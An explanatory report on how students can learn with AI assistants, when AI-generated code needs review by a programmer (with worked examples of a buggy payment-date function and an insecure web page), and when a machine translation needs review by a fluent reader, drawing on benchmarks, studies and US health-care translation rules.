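Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested lighter steering in a real course with a high-stakes exam. He used ten semesters of course materials to build a ChatGPT-based assistant for econometrics, a difficult compulsory subject at a selective Chilean university. Before the midterm, a random third of the students got three messages encouraging them to use it. The messages raised the share who used it by 11 percentage points but didn't improve their marks.

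Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to learn with the assistant. The emails advised them to work through problems step by step, as with a tutor, and to check the answers. They also included prompts for generating practice questions and feedback. The students who got the emails scored 0.21 SD higher and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. As in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the gain was on questions that required written reasoning, not on multiple-choice questions.

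The emails raised the share of students who reported using the assistant mainly as a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If that change explained the whole gain, each student who changed would have improved by about 2 SD, which is not believable. The emails probably also helped in other ways, for example by getting students to do more practice questions. The results may not carry over to other subjects or students, according to *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a post by J-PAL, the research network to which Gallegos belongs.

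Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, tested a simpler kind of steering, taking notes. They had 405 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study two passages, one with a language model and the other with notes, either alone or alongside the model. Three days later, the pupils remembered and understood more of the passage on which they had taken notes. Taking notes alongside the model was better than using the model alone by 0.13 to 0.14 SD, a small gain, but note-taking takes little effort. No group only read the passages, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped or harmed pupils compared with plain reading.

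In the remaining two experiments, the steered learners did no better. Students learned no more from Bassner's programming tutor, which withheld solutions, than from ordinary ChatGPT. In Franco and colleagues' Esperanto trial, short written advice reduced pasting but not mistakes on the exam.

### Why advice sometimes fails

Written advice on its own worked in one trial and failed in another. The Chilean students got three emails over several days, with prompts they could copy, and had time to use them before an exam they needed to pass. The students in Franco and colleagues' trial had about 20 minutes to practise a language they would probably never need. Advice may need time to become a habit, and learners who already mean to study may get more from it, but two trials are too few to confirm either explanation.

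Many learners already seem to know that delegating is bad for learning. At the end of Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students explained in their own words how AI affects learning. Most said that it depends on how people use it, and 43% mentioned the temptation to let AI do the work. Repeating the advice to these students would add little, since their problem is what to do when an assignment is due in an hour.

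Learners also often misjudge which method works. Most of Kreijkes and colleagues' pupils preferred the model to taking notes and thought it had helped them more, though the test showed that taking notes had helped more. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who hadn't been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their later test scores by 25 points, more than six times the actual gain. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close to the actual gain.

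Changing what the tool does may therefore work better than changing what the learner knows. Blocking pasting on laboratory computers led Lehmann and colleagues' students to ask for fewer solutions, without any advice. The Turkish tutor didn't give answers, which the study modes of commercial chatbots also try to avoid. But such limits work only while learners can't easily reach an unrestricted model, and a student can open a second chatbot in another tab. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect tools that ask questions instead of answering them to be no more than "band-aids". The results above give a little more reason for hope, at least for learners who want to learn and have someone to set up the tool for them.

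### Two practice routines

The routines below are inferences from this evidence. No experiment has tested either as a whole, and some steps have much better support than others. In both, the learner tries the task first, gets limited help, then does it again without help.

**For a programmer.** Start by writing the program, even if it doesn't work. Suppose that the student from the first section writes this function to find the longest word in a sentence:

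```
def longest_word(sentence):
    longest = ""
    for word in sentence.split():
        if word > longest:
            longest = word
    return longest
```

Given "the cat chased a butterfly", the function returns "the". The student should spend a few minutes looking for the mistake, then describe what went wrong and ask the model for a hint without any code. A good hint would be to look up what ">" does with two words. Python compares them alphabetically, and "the" comes last. The student can then fix the line by comparing the words' lengths, len(word) and len(longest).

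Next, the student should explain the finished code line by line and ask the model to point out any mistakes in the explanation. Hou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that explaining material to oneself improves understanding and helps people apply it to new problems, though the benefit depends on the quality of the prompts. A day or two later, the student should write the function again with the chatbot closed, then change the task slightly, for instance to find the shortest word. Changing ">" to "<" won't be enough, because the function starts with an empty string, and no word is shorter than that. The changed task therefore tests whether the student understands the code or only remembers it.

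Writing the function again unaided is the best-supported step. It is a form of retrieval practice, and in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment, the children learned as much with generated code as without it when they had to modify every program by hand. The evidence for trying to solve the problem before using the model is weaker. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in Berlin by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in which students who had an AI tutor throughout a study session scored 0.34 SD higher on an exam than students with only the textbook. Students who got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone scored 0.13 SD higher, a gain that could be due to chance. So a delay by itself may not help. But trying to solve a problem is more demanding than reading, and it gives the learner a specific question to ask.

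A complete beginner who doesn't yet know what a loop is will learn little from starting with an empty file, so they should read a worked solution first and then write a similar function without looking at it.

A language learner can write a draft first, using a dictionary only for essential words, and then ask the model to correct it while staying as close as possible to the original. The learner in Seville might write to the landlord, "La caldera está rota desde lunes. ¿Puede enviar alguien?" ("The boiler has been broken since Monday. Can you send someone?"). The model might return "La caldera está rota desde el lunes. ¿Podría enviar a alguien?"

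The learner should find the three differences before asking for an explanation. Spanish needs "el" before the day, and "a" before "alguien" because the person is the object of the verb. "Podría" is more polite than "puede", but the learner's "puede" wasn't wrong. The learner should also ask the model which changes correct mistakes and which are matters of taste, because otherwise they may come to distrust sentences that were fine.

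The learner then writes down the two rules, closes the chat and writes the message again from memory. They can send the corrected version first, since the landlord doesn't care who wrote it, and do the rewriting that evening. A week later, they should write a different message that needs the same rules, such as one asking the landlord to fix a broken window. Some of Lee and Kang's pupils may have relied on a memorised text, which the learner can't do with a new message.

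The comparison step uses the model's text as an example to learn from, an approach with some direct support. Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised with AI-written examples later wrote better without help. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students also wrote better unaided essays a week after studying with AI, though most had used it for explanations. Both results concern writing in general, not writing in a foreign language. The learner still has to look closely at the example. In Li and colleagues' small study, students who compared the suggestions with their own wording wrote better than those who skimmed and accepted them.

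## When does generated code need a programmer's review?

The longest-word function in the previous section returned "the" for a sentence containing "butterfly", so anyone can see that it is faulty without reading the code. Many people now get whole programs from a model and can check them only by looking at the output. That is enough for some programs, but for others it misses the faults that matter most, and someone who could have written the code needs to look at it.

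Suppose the owner of a small gym asks a model for a function that takes the date of a member's last payment and gives the date of the next one, a month later. The model returns this:

```
from datetime import date

def next_payment(last):
    if last.month == 12:
        return date(last.year + 1, 1, last.day)
    return date(last.year, last.month + 1, last.day)
```

The owner tries 15 March 2027, gets 15 April 2027 and starts using the code. But for a member who paid on 31 January, the last line tries to create the date 31 February, and Python stops with an error. If the program charges members one at a time, nobody further down the list gets charged that day.

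A programmer would probably catch this by reading the last line and asking whether each value could ever be invalid. The code handles December separately, so the month is always valid, but it copies the day unchanged into a month that may be shorter. In an ordinary year the function fails on seven dates: 29, 30 and 31 January, and the last day of March, May, August and October. Ten dates picked at random would miss all seven about four times in five, but a programmer would test the ends of the months because dates are a well-known source of bugs.

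The obvious repair, using the last day of the month whenever the day doesn't exist, removes the error and passes a quick test, but it permanently changes some members' payment dates. It turns 31 January into 28 February, and a month later the function starts from 28 February and returns 28 March, so a member who used to pay on the 31st now pays on the 28th. To notice this, a programmer has to look at how the rest of the program uses the function. A better design stores the date the member joined and counts months from that. The gym's owner, not the programmer, has to decide whether to charge on 28 February or 1 March, but may never find out that there is a choice.

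### What each kind of check can show

Running the program shows whether it works for the inputs someone tried. This takes no programming skill, and the gym owner could have found the January fault with a calendar if they had thought to check. But running a program shows only its visible output, so it won't reveal that the program keeps members' passwords in a file that anyone can open.

*Automated tests* are code that runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A model will write dozens on request, and rerunning them after every change shows whether the change broke anything they cover. But the tests are often based on the same understanding of the task as the code. If the model wrote a function that doesn't allow for short months, the tests it writes may leave them out too. Someone who can't program can still ask for the tests as a plain list of inputs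 and expected answers. A gym owner, for example, can judge whether "31 January gives 28 February" is right.

Reading the code is the only one of these checks that covers inputs nobody tried, but a person who can't program learns little from it beyond whether the code looks tidy. They can ask a second model to read it, which costs very little, but they can't tell whether that model is right when it reports a problem or when it reports none.

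### Faults in code from current models

Researchers evaluate generated code with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a fixed way. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) gave seven models 100 change requests that working engineers had written for 87 open-source projects. The typical request was 148 words long, and the typical solution changed 471 lines. The grading gives partial credit, but some requirements are compulsory because a project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept, would reject a change without them.

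Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) sets a stricter standard. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, and a solution that misses a compulsory requirement scores zero. Some requirements don't appear in the request, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private business code that handles things like billing and taxes.

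Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the security of generated code in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real *vulnerabilities* (flaws that an attacker can exploit), removed the code around each one, and had models rewrite it from a description that said what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the old attack still succeeded.

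| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigott | November 2026 | 100 changes to open-source projects | Average score: Claude Opus 5.5 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% |
| Cognition | October 2026 | Changes fit for a maintainer to accept | Average score: Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% |
| Specific Labs | September 2026 | Ten tasks in private company code | Solved: Claude Fable 5.1 38.8% |
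| Wu and colleagues | October 2026 | 450 tasks based on known vulnerabilities | Code works: 73.6% to 91.3% across six models. Works and is secure: 25.1% for the best, Claude Fable 5 |

These figures don't measure how often everyday requests fail. Pigott chose the 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities that had been hard to fix. Cognition also sells a coding agent. Models do far better on short, ordinary programs than on any of these tasks. But the results show that models still often fail on large changes to real software. On 80 of Pigott's 100 tasks, no model got full marks in all five of its attempts, so a model that succeeds once may fail on the next try.

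Human code has faults too. When Cognition's reviewers checked the changes that projects had accepted, they often found subtle cases the original programmers had missed, and in 80% of tasks their reference solution differs from the accepted one.

Code that passes its tests can still be wrong, as with the gym's payment dates. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted how often this happened on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of problems that users had reported in open-source software. Of 14,446 solutions from 39 agents that passed the benchmark's tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed when other researchers strengthened the tests. However, correct code can also fail tests. OpenAI points out that tests in open-source projects can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change and not every acceptable solution. When Shen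 and colleagues looked at 55 solutions they had classed as wrong, 32 had failed on something the original report may not have required.

According to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers rejected 46.41% of the fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, some of them because the problem wasn't worth fixing. Maintainers also reject many fixes from people. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) compared openly AI-generated material in bug reports with the rest. Maintainers rejected 54% of the AI-generated fixes and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest gap was in the code or steps that people supply to reproduce a bug. Maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated examples and 5% of the others, but there were only 34 AI-generated examples.

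### Faults that don't show when the program runs

The security results matter most for people who check code by trying it. Five of the six models Wu and colleagues tested wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks, but none wrote secure code for more than about a quarter. In most cases, then, someone who tried the program would have found that it did what they asked, even though an attack on it still worked.

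Suppose the gym owner now asks for a website where members can see their payments. The owner logs in, sees the right page and is satisfied. But the page's address ends in the member's number, 117, and anyone who changes it to 118 can read the next member's record, because the code never checks who is requesting the page. The owner didn't say that members mustn't see each other's records, since that was too obvious to mention.

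Faults of this kind were among the hardest for the models to avoid. On average, the six models produced working, secure code in 34% of the tasks about *memory safety*, where a program must not read or write beyond the space set aside for its data. They did so in 18% of the tasks about controlling who may do what, and in under 1% of those about withholding data that a reply shouldn't reveal. According to Wu and colleagues, this is because a careful programmer checks the size of a list as part of writing the code well, but nobody can tell from the code alone which data are private.

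Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each request, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. This raised the share of working, secure solutions by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models they tried it on. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 25% to 46%. Anyone can add such a sentence, but it barely helped with withholding data, and most solutions were still insecure.

The security of generated code also depends on the code around it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in real C and C++ projects, varying whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code much less often when the existing code was insecure, with an average gap of 35.4%. Telling them to be careful made them copy insecure code less but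 didn't stop it. A flaw in a project's first version can therefore spread as the project grows, which is a good reason to have a programmer review the code early.

### How well people catch the faults

People who can't program seem to struggle to find errors in generated code even when they know there may be some. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users judged a model's data analyses using explanations in ordinary language. The researchers told them to distrust the AI and rewarded them for doing so. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) review research of this kind and conclude that people without training often can't reliably detect errors even after an explicit warning.

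Fawzy and colleagues also surveyed 162 people who build software by describing to a language model what they want, with equal numbers of non-programmers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code and agreed that it could look right and still behave wrongly. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked generated code before using it, while the only respondents who said they never did were non-programmers. Non-programmers were also the most likely to give up on a fault because they couldn't understand the code.

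These are self-reports, and professionals may overestimate how often they check. Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much people used the tools and how much they still programmed without them, the group someone belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked. People who programmed more without AI checked more often, perhaps because practice maintains the ability to review, or because careful people do more of both.

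Students are also wary of generated code. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) surveyed 61 students, of whom 24 trusted generated code to work, 24 distrusted it, and none chose "highly trust". But a general suspicion of AI doesn't help anyone work out which line to suspect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that it was secure. The assistant was an early one, but the reason for the overconfidence probably still applies. Generated code tends to look equally polished everywhere, so it lacks the clumsy passages that can warn a reviewer where a human author was out of their depth.

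In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of how teams review generated changes that span several files, professional developers complain that an agent presents the parts it probably got right and the parts it probably got wrong in the same way, so they have to check everything carefully. They also complain that it argues confidently for its solution, then may reverse itself completely when challenged. Some reviewers, however, distrust a model's code without any objective reason, according to *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), an experiment with 101 participants.

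Even good reviewers run out of time. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a coding agent, in which the number of lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the increase faded after two months. They also cite records from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams with high AI use spent 91% longer reviewing each proposed change. A person can write a 148-word request in a few minutes, but reading the 471 lines that come back takes much longer, especially if they have to work out why each line is there.

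This affects maintainers of open-source projects most, because strangers can send them as much code as they like. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists reasons maintainers gave for closing contributions they regarded as careless AI output. One was that the sender had offered no evidence of testing the change, and another was that it "looks AI to me". Some maintainers closed such contributions without comment after dealing with several of them. They may still have been reading them, but a maintainer who stops reading will also reject some good work.

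### Can another model do the reviewing?

If models write code faster than people can read it, models could also review it, and there is now good evidence that they find many vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into widely used software, including the Firefox browser. The models got no hint about the flaw. Individually, they found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol at the top. Together, they missed only 23.

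The projects' own checks had missed all of these flaws before the changes went into the software. The human reviewers had the harder job, because they were looking for any kind of problem among mostly sound changes. Still, a model that finds three-quarters of the flaws that experienced teams missed is a valuable reviewer, and almost certainly a better one than a gym owner reading the code alone.

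However, the models' mistakes are a particular problem for an owner who can't program. In 68% of the misses, the model pointed to a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A programmer who looks at the file may find the real problem, but the owner will ask for a fix to the wrong one, get it, and believe the code is safe.

Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 changes to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the stronger standard described above. Even with the most thorough setting they tried, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 accepted 49% and 51%. Over all models and settings, the reviewers rejected only 9% of the correct changes.

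About one in six Django changes that pass their tests is wrong, or about 100 in 600. A reviewer that lets through 45% of the wrong changes and rejects 9% of the correct ones would accept 45 wrong changes and 455 correct ones, cutting the share of wrong code from 17% to 9%. That is a good return on about nine cents a review, the average cost with Opus 5.5, but one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong. The true share may be lower, because more than half of the changes counted as wrong are debatable.

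Asking the model that wrote the code to review it also helps. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in insecure code the agents had just written, they found the flaw 69.9% of the time. A person who can't program should ask for a review as a separate step, preferably also from a different model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the best of six models wrote secure code for 25% of the tasks, but at least one of the six succeeded on 44% of them, which suggests that different models miss different things.

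A second model can't check code against a rule that nobody has stated, such as whether the gym's trainers may see members' medical notes. The owner knows these rules and can help the review by writing them down in ordinary language and asking the model to try to break each one. Companies with programmers use several layers of checks. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a system in which an agent's fix has to pass the test that originally failed, then a review by another model, then the automated tests for the affected parts of the company's code. The fix then goes to the team responsible for that code, where a person decides whether to accept it.

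### Which programs need a programmer

Checking a program by its results is reasonable when the person would recognise a wrong answer, has seen everything the program will work on, and would lose little if it went wrong. A one-off chart of household spending meets all three conditions. The person can add up one month by hand, compare it with the chart, and check that no rows are missing. A script that renames two thousand holiday photos is also fine if it runs on a copy of the folder first. Much of what non-programmers make is probably of this kind. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, 59% of non-programmers had used a model for creative or hobby projects and 52% for small scripts. But 31% had made web or phone apps and 17% had used a model for production work, where more can go wrong.

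A programmer should review any program that stores other people's data or accepts input from strangers. Using such a program as intended won't reveal its security faults, which are the faults current models are worst at avoiding. The people at risk also didn't choose to rely on unreviewed code. The programmer doesn't always have to read all the code. If the gym uses an established payment company and an existing login service, the generated code never handles card numbers or passwords, and a programmer can spend an hour reviewing the rest.

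Programs that handle money need review too, though a non-programmer can do more of the checking. The gym owner could run last year's payments through the new program and compare each date and amount with what the gym charged. That would have caught the January error if anyone had paid on the 31st. It wouldn't test situations that didn't come up last year, such as a refund in the middle of a month.

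If a fault could injure someone, as in software that calculates a drug dose, matching past cases isn't enough, because the dangerous inputs may be too rare to appear in them. This kind of code needs review by a programmer and by someone who knows the subject, who may be different people.

Code that people will keep changing for years needs review even if it works perfectly now. The same calculation may appear in four places, and someone who later corrects it may miss one. Nobody can see that duplication from the output. The person who had an agent build the code may also be unable to explain it, as Balepur and colleagues' students found.

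A program can also come to need review because its use changes, even if its code doesn't. A script that sorts one person's own files is harmless, but if they put it on a website so that friends can upload theirs, it will handle strangers' input and other people's documents, so it needs a programmer's review before it goes up.

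## When does a generated translation need a fluent reader's review?

A faulty program sometimes stops with an error, as the gym's did, but a faulty translation never does. The tenant can't run the boiler letter to check it, and if the landlord doesn't answer, the tenant can't tell whether the Spanish was rude, confusing or fine.

People can notice nonsense in a translation into their own language, though a smooth sentence can still be wrong. But if you send a translation in a language you don't read, you can't judge even its smoothness, and you may not know which language it is in. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate documents and used automatic scoring programs to pick the best version of each. For 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the programs picked a Russian version because they scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.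 A Kazakh reader would see the mistake at once, but a London office that had ordered a Kazakh leaflet might print it.

### Translating the text back

People who can't read the translation usually check it by *back-translation*, which means having the Spanish translated back into English and comparing it with the original. This works best in a new chat, preferably with a different model, because a model that can still see the original may repeat it. The check takes a minute and catches obvious errors, such as a missing paragraph or a Tuesday changed to a Thursday.

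But translating the text back can also hide an error by reversing it. In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The phone produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means something like "Can I look for the car?" The right verb was "registrar". "Search" is an ordinary translation of "buscar", so translating the question back would probably have given "Can I search the car?" and reassured the trooper. A federal judge later ruled that the driver had not validly consented, and excluded the drugs the trooper had found.

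Translating a text back into English does not reveal words that the software left untranslated, because they still look correct in English. Sharif and Tse (2010) checked 76 computer-generated Spanish medicine labels from pharmacies in the Bronx and found errors in half of them. Some labels had phrases such as "once a day" left in English. In Spanish, "once" means eleven, so a patient could read the label as an instruction to take eleven doses.

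Back-translation also raises false alarms, because the second translation can add errors. In *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 translated 1,000 English sentences into 88 languages and back. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the sentences scored 0.96 on average after translation through Romance languages, such as Spanish, and 0.36 through Niger-Congo languages, a large African family. Newer models translate much better, but back-translation still can't show which translation lost the meaning.

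Researchers who use back-translation don't always rely on it alone. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) checked their machine-translated instructions by translating them back. They then asked native speakers of German and Spanish to put the task in their own words, to keep traces of translation from affecting the results.

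### Kinds of error

languagehat's blog post *More on AI Translation* (2025) quotes an essay by Victoria Livingstone, who used to proofread translations. Two of the examples below come from that essay.

| Error | Example | Would translating back reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | "HIP's asthma program", from a health insurance plan called HIP, became "asma de la cadera" (asthma of the hip) | Yes |
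| Omission | "Take two tablets, or one if you are over 65" loses everything after the comma | Yes, if someone compares the texts line by line |
| Wrong level of politeness | The letter to the landlord uses "tú", the familiar Spanish word for "you", instead of the formal "usted" | No, both become "you" |
| Idiom or image taken literally | A notice that compares water pollution to "rubber duckies" becomes one about "patitos de hule" | No, the ducks come back as ducks |
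| Wrong legal term | "Can I search the car?" becomes "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" | Probably not |
| Wrong medical term | "Your Coumadin level was too high" (Coumadin is a blood thinner) became "your soybean level was too high" in Chinese | Yes |

Livingstone tried both of her old examples on ChatGPT in 2025. It translated the asthma programme correctly, even without the rest of the brochure, but it still translated the ducks literally. Her colleague from Mexico City, who didn't share the American association with the toy, had found the comparison bizarre, and as Livingstone remembers it, they had settled on "toys". Two examples prove little, but they suggest that the errors better models remove are mostly ones a back-translation would catch anyway.

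Politeness is hard to translate in both directions. Livingstone cites the translator Daniel Hahn on the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" ("Are you tired?"). In the novel Hahn was translating, it marks the moment when two characters stop being formal with each other. English has only one "you", so a translator has to notice the change and show it another way.

These errors need different reviewers. A native speaker who sees only the Spanish will notice the ducks and the "tú", but not that the dose for people over 65 is missing, because "Take two tablets" is a complete and natural sentence. Only someone who reads both languages and compares the texts sentence by sentence can reliably find omissions.

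### How professionals score a translation

Professional reviewers often use *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). They mark each error in the text, label its type, such as mistranslation, omission, terminology or style, and rate its severity, which determines the penalty points. In the version that Kanojia and colleagues used, a minor error adds 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 10.

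Suppose one translation of a 1,000-word consent form contains fifteen slightly awkward phrases, and another reads smoothly but gives one dose as 10 mg instead of 1 mg. Under MQM, the awkward translation gets 15 penalty points and the dangerous one gets 10, so the dangerous one scores better. Anyone who buys translations by MQM score should therefore reject any text with a critical error, whatever its total.

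The weights also vary. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) starts each text at 10 and subtracts 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 for a minor, medium or major error. GPT-5.2 translated four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, and two experienced translators agreed on the errors. Translations from a plain request scored 7.84, equivalent to about seven medium errors in an editorial of about 560 words. When the request also explained the model's role, the readers and the purpose of the text, the score was 8.66, equivalent to between four and five medium errors. Anyone can add these details with little effort, but unidiomatic phrasing persisted whatever the request.

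Large evaluations often use a simpler method, *Error Span Annotation*, in which reviewers mark errors as minor or major without sorting them into types, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Even trained reviewers disagree a lot about where the errors are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.45 between separate rounds of human marking, on a scale where 1 means the marked words were identical.

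### Where current models match human translators

On ordinary text in widely used languages, the best models now translate about as well as professionals, and sometimes better. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition in which professional annotators score translations. In nine of 15 language pairs, the annotators reliably preferred at least one system's translation to the human one, which was among the winners in the other six. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

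In Kanojia and colleagues' reanalysis of 2026 translation scores, people who translated from scratch narrowly ranked first. They averaged 83.7 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 83. The human average covers only six of the 16 language pairs studied, while Gemini's covers a larger set of passages that included other languages. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer and may have closed the gap.

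The type of text matters more than this small difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents, such as news and software menus, and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshots, mostly transcribed speech and social media posts. Speech was also the hardest type to translate in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues think this is because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes, which a model then translated faithfully. A phone interpreting a conversation in a noisy room could make the same kind of error.

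Older tests can make models look better. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), the top systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, a well-known set of texts in 55 languages and dialects, but the 2026 competition's texts are much harder.

Surprisingly, Kocmi and colleagues found literature the easiest type of text to translate. However, they deliberately picked the hardest news, speech and social media texts they could find and didn't do the same for stories. Their English story was amateur fiction from a fan site, and annotators looked for errors rather than judging literary quality.

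In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen keen readers compared two English versions of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. One version was by the published translator, and the other was by a system that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to draft, review and revise. After reading about 30 pages of each, the readers preferred to continue with the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases, a reliable difference.

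The readers were keen to go on reading the AI version in 54% of cases, compared with 66% for the human one. The AI version's quality varied more within a single book, and one reader described it as "translation for dummies". The readers couldn't reliably tell which version was which (17 correct guesses out of 30) and tended to prefer the one they believed was human, so some of their preference for the human version may be prejudice. They judged only the English, so the experiment can't show which version was more faithful to the original.

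Translations into less-resourced languages, those with little digital text for a model to learn from, are harder to assess. The case of Russian appearing in place of Kazakh suggests that models, particularly smaller ones, can switch to a bigger neighbouring language. But Kanojia and colleagues' entry scored highest in Armenian and lowest in German, which has far more text. They warn against ranking languages by these scores, because the texts and the amount of scoring differed between languages. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no recent human evaluation, and a model's fluent output in one of them is no evidence that the translation is right.

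### Using a model to check a translation

A second model is a worse checker than a second translator. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, four models overlapped with the human reviewers by about 0.3, compared with 0.45 between the humans. Dedicated software can be much worse. Kanojia and colleagues found that one error-finding program flagged 6.8 errors per paragraph where human annotators had marked 0.7. Somebody who doesn't read the language can't tell which one of the nine or ten flagged errors is real.

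Automatic judges also have their own biases. All the ones that Ferstler and colleagues tried favoured the AI version of the novels. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked translations from scratch in the middle, although human annotators ranked them first. The judge's top-ranked translations were machine translations that people had post-edited. The paper suggests that post-editing may produce more polished work, or that the judge may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the original. The human scores fit the second explanation better.

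In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professional translation companies assessed more than a million words of literary translation by four models. Having the models revise their own translations reliably improved fluency and style, but the gains in accuracy were weaker and less consistent. The smoother text may be a disadvantage for a reader who can't check the original, because clumsy wording is one of the few signs of an error.

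### Medicine, law and emergencies

Most of the evidence on harm comes from hospitals, and much of it concerns older software. Khoong and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency-department discharge instructions. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Doctors judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese sentences could cause significant harm. At about six and a half sentences per patient, that is roughly one potentially harmful sentence for every eight Spanish-speaking patients and one for every two Chinese-speaking patients.

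Taira and colleagues (2021) tested common emergency-department instructions in seven languages and found that Google Translate kept the meaning in 94% of cases for Spanish but only 55% for Armenian. The soybean example comes from their study. In Armenian, an instruction about taking ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile.

Human translators make dangerous mistakes too. Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared professional translations of children's discharge instructions with those of Google Translate and ChatGPT. In Spanish and Portuguese, the software did about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, about a third of ChatGPT's translations and a quarter of Google's contained an error that could matter clinically, compared with 8% of the professional ones. Current models would probably do better in all these studies and make few absurd errors, but the errors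 that remain will be harder to notice, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

In law, the best-known evidence is individual cases like the Kansas search. These can't show how often errors happen, but they do show that one mistranslated verb can decide a case. Both sides of a written contract at least have time to find a translator, unlike a driver stopped at the roadside.

### What the rules require

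American health-care organisations must have a person check some machine translations. The duty comes from a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. According to the National Health Law Program (2024), the section covers organisations that receive federal funds, federal health programmes, and the marketplaces and plans that the Act created. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires review by a "qualified human translator" in any of three situations:

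- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of someone with limited English;
- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A consent form meets all three conditions. A notice of a clinic's opening hours may meet none, although an error in it could lead a patient to come on the wrong day. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* calls the federal framework ambiguous and notes that states add their own rules on disclosure and review.

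The duty was still in force in July 2026, when the review clause remained in the eCFR. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) reported in June that a federal court had struck down parts of the regulation, but those parts extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity and did not concern translation.

Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes official guidance that a bilingual person may be neither comfortable interpreting nor qualified to do it. In an emergency, if no qualified interpreter is immediately available, staff can temporarily work without one, but a qualified interpreter should later confirm what people said. The regulation binds organisations, so it doesn't protect a patient who uses a phone to translate a leaflet at home.

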